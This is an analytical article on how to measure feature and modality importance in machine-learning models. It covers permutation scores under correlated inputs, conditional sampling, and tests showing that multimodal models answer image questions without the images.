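The final score divides up only the unique parts, so it is undefined when both are zero. This happens for exact duplicates and for the task where exactly one input must be "yes", both of which the paper uses to test its estimates of the four parts. By the paper's definition, it also happens whenever the two modalities have the same statistical relationship to the output. One test of the score itself adds two independent inputs with identical distributions. The paper reports a share of about 50% for each and treats this as confirmation, but both unique parts should be zero, so the result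 probably reflects small errors in the estimates.

Results from real models raise further doubts. Replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered the text's average share only from 57.4% to 52.3%. The filler could still affect the model's output, so the share need not fall to zero, but a user would expect removing the question to change it more. Adding noise to the images raised their share from 42.6% to 44.9%. The paper acknowledges that its estimates are sensitive to noise in the embeddings.

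Ma and Yu (2025), in *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition*, keep all four parts. Their model weights each modality by its unique information, gives the joint part a weight of its own and assigns the shared part to one modality or the other by a virtual coin toss at each step of training. On average, the weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{U_1 + R/2}{T}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{U_2 + R/2}{T}, \qquad w_{\text{joint}} = \frac{S}{T},$$

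where $T$ is the sum of the four parts. Exact duplicates would get 50% each, and a task that requires both inputs would give 100% to the joint part. The equal division of shared information is still a convention, but it is at least explicit. The weights belong to a model built around the decomposition, so they don't explain one that already exists. For an existing model, it is safer to report the four parts in bits than to turn them into shares.

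If $x_1 = x_2$ in all real data, the models $x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ give the same outputs on that data, so even a perfect decomposition of a model's inputs and outputs couldn't distinguish them. Their shuffling scores differ only because shuffling creates examples in which $x_1 \neq x_2$.

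## When shuffling pairs inputs that never occur together

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in real data, the models $x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ agree on all of it, so shuffling can distinguish them only by creating cases that never occur. Whenever the shuffled input is correlated with the others, shuffling makes the model extrapolate, which means predicting for inputs unlike any in its training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, for which shuffling creates pregnant men. Shuffling X-rays can likewise pair an image of clear lungs with a report of pneumonia, or a child's chest with an 80-year-old's report. If the model saw only matching pairs in training, the training data did not determine how it should respond to a mismatch, so the importance score depends partly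 on an arbitrary response.

Pairs that rarely or never occur in real data can make up much of the shuffled data. Suppose two normally distributed inputs each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. They differ by more than 0.9 in about 4% of real cases, but in about 52% of shuffled cases.

### A simulation with a known answer

Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on data from a formula with ten inputs:

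$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

Every input was equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs were independent except for $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. For each setting, the researchers repeatedly generated 2,000 examples and trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model. They then ranked the inputs by permutation importance, from 1 for the least important to 10 for the most.

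The first five inputs have the same coefficient, so they should tie. With no correlation, they tied in all three kinds of model. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient. The linear models kept the correct order, so the error appeared only with both correlated inputs and a flexible model.

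More data reduced the error but did not always remove it. In a variation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, which should put their average rank at 4. The excess importance disappeared in larger datasets when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 examples.

A simpler simulation shows how forests mispredict shuffled inputs. The target is $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Suppose both inputs are 0.1 and a shuffle changes $x_2$ to 0.9. The correct prediction is still 0.1, but there are no training examples near this combination. Each tree predicts the average of the training examples in the final branch that the shuffled input reaches, and those examples may have both inputs near 0.1 or both near 0.9. If the trees divide evenly between these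 two groups, the forest predicts about 0.5, so $x_2$ looks important.

Neural networks had a different problem. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the same formula, and the networks' predictions varied much more on inputs away from the training examples. Shuffling creates such inputs, so it added erratic errors.

Later experiments suggest that the bias is more consistent in forests than in neural networks. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-input test with different software. The correlated pair's scores rose for the forest but stayed close to their uncorrelated values for the neural network. The network also explained about 99% of the variation in new answers, compared with 85% for the forest.

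Even without a consistent bias, the score from a single network can be unreliable. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, trained 100 neural networks on separate samples of 200 examples. Two nearly identical inputs had about the same influence on the answer, and their permutation scores averaged 0.47 and 0.51 across the networks. In the most extreme network, the scores were 0.20 and 0.93. Some of that gap may be real, since a network can rely more on one near-copy than the other.

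Linear models with interactions can also extrapolate badly. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted Boston house prices with a linear model that included products of pairs of inputs. The model explained about 92% of the variance in prices, which was about 84. Yet shuffling ZN, a measure of residential zoning, raised the squared error by about 220, far more than the error of always predicting the average price. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), one artificial combination of inputs used to compute Shapley values produced a prediction of −1,000.

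### Four scores for the same linear model

Removal methods can disagree about correlated inputs even when the model extrapolates perfectly. Suppose the answer $y$ is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the model predicts exactly $x_1 + x_2$. Replacing $x_1$ with $x_1'$ changes the prediction by $x_1' - x_1$. The noise is unrelated to this change, so the expected squared error rises by $\mathbb{E}[(x_1' - x_1)^2]$.

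- **Shuffling.** The replacement comes from another case and is independent of $x_1$, so their difference has a variance of 2 and the loss rises by 2.
- **Mean replacement.** The replacement is always 0, so the loss rises by $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2] = 1$.
- **Conditional sampling.** For a given $x_2$, the average value of $x_1$ is $0.9x_2$, and its variance around that average is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The real value and the replacement vary independently around the same average, so the loss rises by 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38.
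- **Refitting.** The best prediction from $x_2$ alone is $0.9x_2 + x_2 = 1.9x_2$. It misses only the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ can't predict, so the loss rises by 0.19.

If the correlation is 0, $x_2$ gives no information about $x_1$. The variance of 0.19 then becomes 1, and the last two scores become 2 and 1. The scores for shuffling and mean replacement do not change.

| Removal method | Score at correlation 0.9 | Score at correlation 0 | Question |
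|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2 | 2 | How much worse is this model if $x_1$ comes from an unrelated case? |
| Mean replacement | 1 | 1 | How much worse is this model if $x_1$ is always average? |
| Conditional sampling | 0.38 | 2 | How much worse is this model if $x_1$ is only a plausible match for $x_2$? |
| Refitting | 0.19 | 1 | How much worse is the best new model without $x_1$? |

Conditional sampling gives twice the refitting score because the random replacement adds its own variation to the error. In *LUCID*, Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026) split the conditional score for a single case into two parts. One is the variance of the predictions over all plausible replacements, and the other is the squared distance between the original prediction and the average of those predictions. In the linear example, both parts average 0.19 over the dataset, but a single case scores 0.19 + 1 =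 1.19 if $x_1$ is 1 above its expected value and 0.19 if $x_1$ equals its expected value.

At a correlation of 0.9, the two separate refitting scores add up to only 0.38, but removing both inputs and refitting would add a loss equal to the variance of $x_1 + x_2$, which is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.8$. Low separate scores therefore do not mean that both inputs can be removed. For this reason, Hooker and Mentch consider jointly removing or shuffling pairs of inputs, then refitting, the most reliable check they know of.

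### Keeping shuffled values plausible

Carolin Strobl and colleagues introduced conditional permutation for random forests in 2008. The method first finds the inputs strongly correlated with $x_1$. The values at which each tree splits these inputs divide the cases into bins. The method then shuffles $x_1$ only within each bin, so every case receives a value from another case whose correlated inputs are similar.

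Zhu and Apley note that narrow bins avoid most extrapolation when few inputs are correlated. When many are, the bins have to be wide to contain enough cases, so shuffling within them again produces implausible combinations.

Borgonovo and colleagues' restricted permutation doesn't need bins. It builds on a method from Fisher and colleagues and has four steps:

1. Rank the values of each input and replace them with the values that have the same ranks in a standard normal distribution.
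2. Predict the transformed $x_1$ from the other transformed inputs, and compute each case's residual, the difference between its actual and predicted values.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases.
4. Add the shuffled residuals to the predictions and convert the results back to the original scale.

In the linear example, a case with $x_2 = 1$ has a predicted $x_1$ of 0.9. If it receives a residual of −0.3 from another case, its new $x_1$ is 0.6. The ranks used in the first step keep the new values within the range of the data, which shuffling residuals alone does not guarantee. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new cases have the same distribution as the real ones if the transformed inputs are jointly normal.

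In the ten-input test, the correct conditional score for $x_1$ is 0.1667 without correlation and 0.0332 with a correlation of 0.9. Restricted permutation gave nearly correct scores for the linear model and the neural network, but its results for the forest varied more. On the Boston data, it reduced the score for zoning from about 220 to 0.72. A related method from the same paper, which generates artificial copies of the inputs called knockoffs, reduced it only to 54. The two methods should give the same score if their assumptions hold. The gap suggests that the assumptions fail for these data or that at least one estimate is poor, so restricting a shuffle does not guarantee a trustworthy score.

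### Testing a forest for extrapolation

These methods take more work than ordinary shuffling, so *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) gives a way to check whether they are necessary for a forest's permutation scores. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers unrelated to everything else. After training, the analyst shuffles each input in turn and measures how far each altered case is from the training examples in the same leaf, averaged over the trees. If shuffling $x_1$ produces larger distances than shuffling the random column, the forest is probably extrapolating.

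To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the test repeatedly and randomly swaps the two distances within each case, recalculating the average difference each time. The p-value is the share of recalculated differences that are more extreme than the original.

In a simulation with 500 examples, the test's p-values were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002 for two inputs with a correlation of 0.75, while the medians for the independent inputs were well above 0.5. The test also detected extrapolation when the two inputs were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which determine each other almost completely but have no linear correlation. In another simulation, shuffling ranked two independent inputs below six correlated ones, whereas conditional permutation ranked them as the most important.

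A correlation of 0.25 slightly inflated the scores but did not produce consistently low p-values. Foote and Krizanc advise against relying on the usual 0.05 threshold because a small bias can still change the order of closely ranked inputs.

The test also stops working when there are many inputs, because the distances for correlated and independent inputs become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 examples and up to 250 inputs, the p-values for correlated inputs rose as inputs were added. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the inputs into a few summary variables. An image classifier takes many thousands of pixels as input and usually has no tree branches, so the test can't be applied to it directly.

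### The dispute over conditional scores

Hooker and Mentch argue that analysts should stop using unrestricted shuffling when inputs are correlated, and recommend conditional sampling or refitting instead. Zhu and Apley agree that extrapolation is a problem, but they consider it just as serious that conditional scores can understate the importance of an input that the model uses heavily. For a linear model with coefficient $\beta$ and inputs with a correlation of $\rho$, the shuffling and conditional scores are

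$$2\beta^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\beta^2(1-\rho^2).$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional score approaches zero, although the model's response to a change in the input stays the same. This can change how inputs rank. If the earlier example also had an independent input $x_3$ with a coefficient of 0.5, $x_3$ would have a conditional score of $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$, higher than the 0.38 for $x_1$, even though $x_1$ has twice the coefficient. Zhu and Apley also point out that the correlation may not last. If someone later changes $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, the predictions will change by the full amount.

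Shapley values computed with conditional sampling can also be nonzero for an input that the model ignores. Suppose the model is linear in $x_1$, with a coefficient of 1, and ignores $x_2$. Zhu and Apley show that the averages of the squared Shapley values are $1 - 3\rho^2/4$ for $x_1$ and $\rho^2/4$ for $x_2$. When the correlation $\rho$ between the inputs is 0.9, these averages are 0.39 and 0.20, so $x_2$ gets about half as much credit as $x_1$.

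Wang and colleagues defend conditional scores but warn that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the input is unimportant. A score of zero can mean that the model ignores the input, that the other inputs completely determine its value, or that all its plausible values lead to the same prediction. They recommend also scoring correlated inputs as a group.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In the linear example, the correct value is 2 for how strongly the model responds to unrelated values of $x_1$, and 0.38 for how much it uses what $x_1$ adds to $x_2$. The extrapolation objection is a separate one, that shuffling may not measure the response reliably in a model that did not learn the correct formula everywhere. Users who expect mismatched inputs, such as reports filed under the wrong patient, may want to include the model's response to them, but for other users that response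 is a source of error.

Zhu and Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, measures the response without moving far from real data. It divides the range of $x_1$ into short intervals. For each case in an interval, it runs the model once with $x_1$ at each end of the interval, leaving all other inputs unchanged. It averages the differences between the two predictions within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to get a curve of the predicted effect of $x_1$. The variance of this curve is the importance score. In the linear example, the curve is $x_1$ itself apart from a constant, so the score is 1 at any correlation.

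To include interactions, Zhu and Apley link the differences for individual cases into many separate curves and take the variance over all of them. In a test with four inputs and 10,000 examples, a forest's permutation scores were 2.01 for $x_3$ and 1.87 for $x_2$. The new method gave 1.24 for $x_3$ and 1.65 for $x_2$, which is the correct order because $x_2$ also has an effect through an interaction. It took 2–3 seconds per input, while 50 shuffles took between 10 seconds and a minute.

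Borgonovo and colleagues also tested, on the ten-input data, two other scores based on accumulated local effects. One gave equal importance to the five inputs with equal coefficients, despite the correlation. The other ranked the inputs incorrectly, and its values depended on the width of the intervals.

The method scores individual numeric inputs, and Zhu and Apley extend it to categories, such as whether a day is a holiday. Applying it to whole chest X-rays or reports would be difficult, because almost every one is unique and there is no natural way to sort them into intervals or categories.

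### What shuffling measures for whole modalities

Correlation between modalities can affect the Perceptual Score, which shuffles a whole modality and measures the loss of accuracy. *SHAPE* derives this from the definition of accuracy as the probability that the correct label equals the model's answer, $y^*$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now two modalities, shuffling $x_2$ preserves the relationship between $x_1$ and the label but makes $x_2$ independent of both. The score for the second modality is then

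$$P_2 = \frac{1}{Z}\iint P(x_2)\,\big[P(y^*, x_1 \mid x_2) - P(y^*, x_1)\big]\,dx_1\,dx_2,$$

where $Z$ is the normalising constant. The first term in the brackets is the probability of finding $x_1$ together with the label $y^*$ when the second modality is $x_2$. The other term is the probability of finding them together in the dataset as a whole. The paper concludes that the score implicitly measures the correlation between the modalities.

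However, correlation can change a modality's score only if the model uses that modality. If the model ignores $x_2$, the two terms cancel out over the dataset and the score is zero, no matter how strong the correlation is.

Suppose a model diagnoses an illness exactly when both the X-ray and the report show a certain sign, and it is always right. Each modality shows the sign in 20% of patients. If the signs occur independently, shuffling the X-rays lowers accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. If they always occur together, it lowers accuracy by 16 points. A new model fitted without X-rays would be 4 points less accurate than the original in the first case and equally accurate in the second, because the report alone would determine the diagnosis. The correlation therefore increases the X-ray's measured importance under shuffling but reduces it under refitting.

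*SHAPE* also argues that an ordinary shuffle mixes two effects, and it separates swaps between examples with the same label from swaps between examples with different labels. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost, as a percentage of its original accuracy. The premise and the hypothesis are the two sentences in each pair.

| Model and swapped modality | Ordinary shuffle | Same label | Different label |
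|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, early fusion: text | 65.00 | −0.04 | 97.34 |
| Tweets, early fusion: image | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Spoken clips, early fusion: text | 21.76 | −0.47 | 59.85 |
| Sentence pairs, late fusion: premise | 6.97 | 6.94 | 7.30 |
| Sentence pairs, late fusion: hypothesis | 52.33 | 7.07 | 60.69 |
| Sentence pairs, dynamic dense fusion: premise | 48.40 | 48.24 | 48.66 |
| Sentence pairs, dynamic dense fusion: hypothesis | 61.06 | 48.09 | 67.54 |

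For the tweets, replacing the text with another text of the same sentiment did not reduce accuracy, but using a text with a different sentiment eliminated nearly all of it. The model took the sentiment from the text, whether or not the text matched the image. Similarly, the late-fusion model for sentence pairs lost little accuracy when it received a different hypothesis with the same label, so it mostly guessed the label from the hypothesis alone.

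The dynamic model lost 48% of its accuracy after the same kind of swap, which shows that its answers depended on the particular pair of sentences. But some of that loss may come from correct answers that the test counts as wrong. A hypothesis that contradicts its own premise may be unrelated to a different premise, so "neutral" could be the right answer for the new pair.

The labels in these two datasets are balanced, so about a third of the swaps in an ordinary shuffle should be between examples with the same label. For the tweet texts, this predicts an ordinary score of about 65, which matches the reported score. For the late-fusion hypotheses, it predicts about 43 rather than the reported 52, so those figures are inconsistent with each other.

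Swapping inputs between examples with the same label reduces contradictions about the answer but doesn't prevent extrapolation. Two patients with pneumonia can differ in age, sex and which lung is affected, so one patient's X-ray can still conflict with the other's report. Conditional sampling has to match the replacement X-ray to everything in the report, not just the diagnosis.

### Why plausible images and reports are hard to sample

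Conditional permutation could be applied to modalities by shuffling X-rays only among patients with matching reports. But if the reports cover 14 findings that can each be present or absent, there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible combinations, before considering age, sex or the position of each finding. Most hospitals would have few or no matches for unusual patients. Matching on only a few broad categories would provide more matches, but some X-rays would again be paired with reports that don't fit them.

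Existing tools for conditional sampling mostly generate values for tables. Burk and colleagues provide one based on normal distributions, which works only for numbers, and two based on decision trees, which also handle categories. Even for tables, the relationship between inputs can be hard to learn. An input's average may be easy to predict while its spread changes from case to case, or its plausible values may fall into several separate ranges. Wang and colleagues found that approximations can produce biased scores for individual cases but accurate averages over a dataset, because the errors cancel out.

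*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) avoids learning the full distribution by predicting only an input's average value and adding a residual from another case. This suits a blood pressure reading better than an image. The average of all X-rays that fit a report would be blurred, and adding the residual from another patient's scan could leave traces of two bodies in one picture. The model would then have to extrapolate again.

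A generative model could produce sharper replacements, but it is hard to check whether they cover the right range. A report that says "small shadow in the left lung" fits many possible X-rays, but the dataset contains only one of them. If the generator always draws the most typical shadow, the predictions will vary too little and the X-ray may seem unimportant. If it draws shadows in the wrong places, the score will again include the effect of mismatches. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the loss has an upper limit, the error in the score shrinks at least as fast as the error in the estimated distribution. This guarantee is useful only if the generator's error is small, which is hard to establish for images and reports.

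## Testing whether large multimodal models use an image or a sound

People who use a large multimodal model through a web service usually can't retrain it or inspect its internal activity, and plausible replacement images are hard to generate. They can still change what the model receives and compare its answers:

1. Choose questions with known answers, and fix the model version, the prompt, the settings and the grading rules.
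2. Ask each question with the correct image or sound.
3. Ask it again without that input, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.
4. Ask it again with an input from another question, as *EngIntervene* did.
5. Compare the answers question by question as well as the average accuracies.

Keeping the prompt fixed is difficult because prompts often mention the input. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues told models that they were looking at a radiology image and kept that sentence in the prompt when they left the image out. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim removed both the image and the prompt's mention of it. Keeping the mention changes only the image but makes the prompt false, as it would be after a failed upload. Removing the mention shows how a model answers when nothing suggests that an image exists, but the new wording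 could also affect accuracy.

A model's settings can also differ between tests with and without the input. Asadi and colleagues ran OpenAI's model with high reasoning on questions with images and medium reasoning on questions without, because the model sometimes never finished at the high setting. The change made no significant difference on the datasets they checked, but in general, less reasoning could lower accuracy without images and make the images look more important than they are.

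### Judging the model or the benchmark

If accuracy barely falls without the images, the model may be ignoring them, or the questions may not need them. For example, a model with perfect vision could still name the colour of a ripe banana without seeing the photograph. A small drop can therefore reflect the model, the benchmark, or both, and further evidence is needed to tell which.

An analyst can show that a benchmark's text gives away the answers by finding one system that scores far above chance without the images, whether or not other models answer the same way. Showing that a model neglects images requires using questions whose wording doesn't determine the answer, or swapping in wrong images that should change the answer.

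People recognised what the video, sound and text in the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* depict about equally often from each input (93–95% of the time), which makes it close to a fair test of models. Across ten models, replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on average, replacing the video lowered it by 6.1, and replacing the sound had little effect. Most of this difference probably comes from the models rather than from how informative each input was. One of the ten, GPT-4o-mini, received the sound only as a written description.

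### Scoring individual video questions

Park, Jang and colleagues, in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, score single questions in order to judge benchmarks. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, each question with the video alone, the subtitles alone and both. Let $a(S)$ be 1 if the answer from the inputs in $S$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With these two modalities, the question-level score is

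$$\text{score}(\text{video}) = a(\text{video, subtitles}) - a(\text{subtitles}).$$

This is the loss from removing the video, measured on one question, so it can only be −1, 0 or 1. With more modalities, the score compares the model's average performance over all combinations that contain the modality and at least one other with its average over all non-empty combinations without it. Unlike a Shapley value, the score never uses the model's performance with that modality alone.

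The pattern of correct answers then determines each question's type. The last two columns give the share of each type in TVQA, which has questions about television series, and AVQA, which has questions about everyday sounds and scenes.

| Type of question | Correct with video / subtitles / both | Video score | Subtitle score | TVQA | AVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | yes / yes / yes | 0 | 0 | 35.1% | 78.5% |
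| Video is enough | yes / no / yes or no | 1 or 0 | 0 or −1 | 33.9% | 11.7% |
| Subtitles are enough | no / yes / yes or no | 0 or −1 | 1 or 0 | 22.0% | 4.9% |
| Needs both | no / no / yes | 1 | 1 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Never correct | no / no / no | 0 | 0 | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Wrong only with both | yes / yes / no | −1 | −1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If both scores are zero, either input alone may be enough, or the model may always fail, so the scores are useful only alongside the model's answers. Failure also depends on which model is tested. In a check with human participants, people could answer 8 of 11 "never correct" questions from the video, but GPT-4 Turbo had not understood the video well enough.

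Lucky guesses make questions that need both inputs look rarer than they are. TVQA questions have five options, so a model guessing from one input is right 20% of the time. It fails with each input alone in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, so the test misses the other 36% of questions that need both. Park and colleagues also split long clips into segments and counted an answer as correct if any segment produced it. With three segments, guessing from the video succeeds 49% of the time, and the test would miss more than half of the questions that need both. Even so, such questions would remain a small minority. The human participants found none among the questions on which they all agreed.

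The AVQA result should be interpreted with more caution. The benchmark's designers wanted most questions to need both sound and picture, but Park and colleagues replaced each sound with a written label such as "civil defense siren". A label can reveal an answer that a listener would have to work out from the recording.

TVQA questions that GPT-4 Turbo could answer from one input also depended mostly on that input in other models. Park and colleagues tested four video models on these questions with wrong subtitles or wrong videos. On the subtitle questions, wrong subtitles lowered accuracy by 51.4 points on average and wrong videos by 2.5. On the video questions, averaging the four models' individual results gives a drop of 19.4 points with wrong videos and 1.3 with wrong subtitles. The drop from wrong videos on the video questions is smaller than the drop from wrong subtitles on the subtitle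 questions partly because the models' vision is weaker, so they answered fewer video questions correctly even with the right inputs.

### Describing images that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" for an answer that describes a missing image without expressing doubt. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, licence plates, birds and paintings, and sent them without any image to OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

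On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. For most of them, the rate rose to 90–100% with a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. When the researchers asked which tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd.

GPT-5 judged the answers and counted an answer as a mirage if it mentioned neither a missing image nor uncertainty. The models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat applications than through the API. Most of that advantage disappeared when a line was added saying there was one attachment.

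The researchers also used such a line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases were more common in total. They included conditions that would call for urgent action, such as heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers. Because the researchers added a false line about an attachment, these results are a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would receive such a diagnosis. But software that loses an image while passing a request along could send the model a very similar message.

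Mirages show that a model can fail to notice a missing image. A model that describes a kidney slide it was never given might still read a real slide correctly, so measuring its reliance on images requires testing it both with and without them.

### The share of accuracy that remains

Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three medical or biological and three general. They calculated a "mirage score" by dividing each model's accuracy without images (or video frames) by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images or frames. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the upper end.

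One minus this ratio is the model-normalised accuracy drop of Gat and colleagues, with omission in place of shuffling:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Acc}(M \setminus \{m\})}{\text{Acc}(M)} = \frac{\text{Acc}(M) - \text{Acc}(M \setminus \{m\})}{\text{Acc}(M)}.$$

A mirage score of 0.75 is therefore an image importance of 0.25. But the mirage score doesn't fall to zero for a model that fully needs the image, because the model can still guess. If questions have four options and the model's accuracy with images is 60%, guessing without them gives 25% accuracy and a score of 0.25/0.60 ≈ 0.42. On yes-or-no questions, a model with 75% accuracy with images would score 0.50/0.75 ≈ 0.67. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists entirely of yes-or-no questions, which may partly explain why the medical scores are higher.

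Subtracting the guessing rate $c$ from both accuracies gives a better estimate of what the text contributes:

$$\text{corrected ratio} = \frac{\text{Acc}(M \setminus \{m\}) - c}{\text{Acc}(M) - c}.$$

The study gives enough detail to calculate this for three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM expert medical knowledge, and MMMU-Pro university subjects. The guessing rate is 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

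| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy with images | Without images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
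| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The correction lowers the average ratio from 0.63 to 0.47. The text still accounts for much of these models' success, but less than the mirage scores suggest. Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them, but Gemini 3 Pro's results on two benchmarks contradict this. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points from them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points.

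Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. It may use images more than the other two models do, or it may have declined to answer more often when it had no image, which would push its score towards or below the guessing rate. Counting refusals separately would help distinguish these explanations.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

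Asadi and colleagues propose repairing benchmarks with B-Clean, a method that deletes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. For the three models in the table, this removed 74–77% of each benchmark.

Many of the deleted questions may have been valid. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of questions, even if every question needs its image. With ten models, the figure is 94%. Asking each question several times, and deleting only those that a model answers correctly more often than chance, would remove fewer valid questions.

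After the cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The new gaps were 1.1 points on 428 questions and 2.0 points on 514, so both swaps could be due to chance. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the guessing rate, so the remaining questions may include many whose wording suggests a wrong answer. That would make them an unusual sample of questions about images.

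### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for flawed questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. It did worse in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

The model may reason cautiously from the question when it detects that the image is missing, but also draw on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if an image were present. In support of this, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests familiarity with its questions or their style.

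The comparison covers only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so it added more than the information that the image was missing. Whatever the cause, a benchmark designer who relies on the guessing prompt alone could underestimate how much the wording reveals about the answer.

The clearest evidence of whether a benchmark requires images comes from a model that can't process them. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions that are not public, it beat all the large multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

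The small model can't read X-rays, so it must have learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions and answer options are worded. The radiologists had no such training. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence of skill with X-rays, but the small model's result doesn't show that the large models relied on the same regularities.

### Looking for mirages inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can investigate whether something like a mirage also occurs when an image is present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) did this for two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in very similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it needed an image when it had none.

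To keep topic and wording from revealing whether a response was labeled mirage-like, the researchers rephrased each question four times and looked for pairs about the same image in which one version produced a mirage-like response and the other did not. Simple classifiers then predicted the label from the model's activity while it had the image. On questions about radiology images, they were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used the difference in activity between the two versions reached 97% for Ovis and 96% for Qwen. On MedXpertQA, the classifiers that used this difference reached only 71% and 76%.

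Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that results vary between benchmarks because a model may sometimes answer directly from the text and sometimes form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Cleaning up a benchmark's wording would help only in the first case. They have not yet tested this hypothesis by altering the model's internal activity.

The labels are also uncertain. If a question's wording and its image both suggest pneumonia, a model that uses the image can still give the same answer in similar words when the image is removed. The classifiers may therefore detect that the two inputs are redundant, or how confident the model is, rather than whether the model ignored the image.

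### Benchmarks where missing images cost more

On some newer benchmarks, accuracy falls a long way without images. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,466 questions from Korean examinations, excluding those that any of four multimodal models could answer. Without images, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 45.2% to 20.4%, and GPT-5 mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%. The paper reports the same accuracies with images for a harder subset of 627 questions, so the test probably used that subset.

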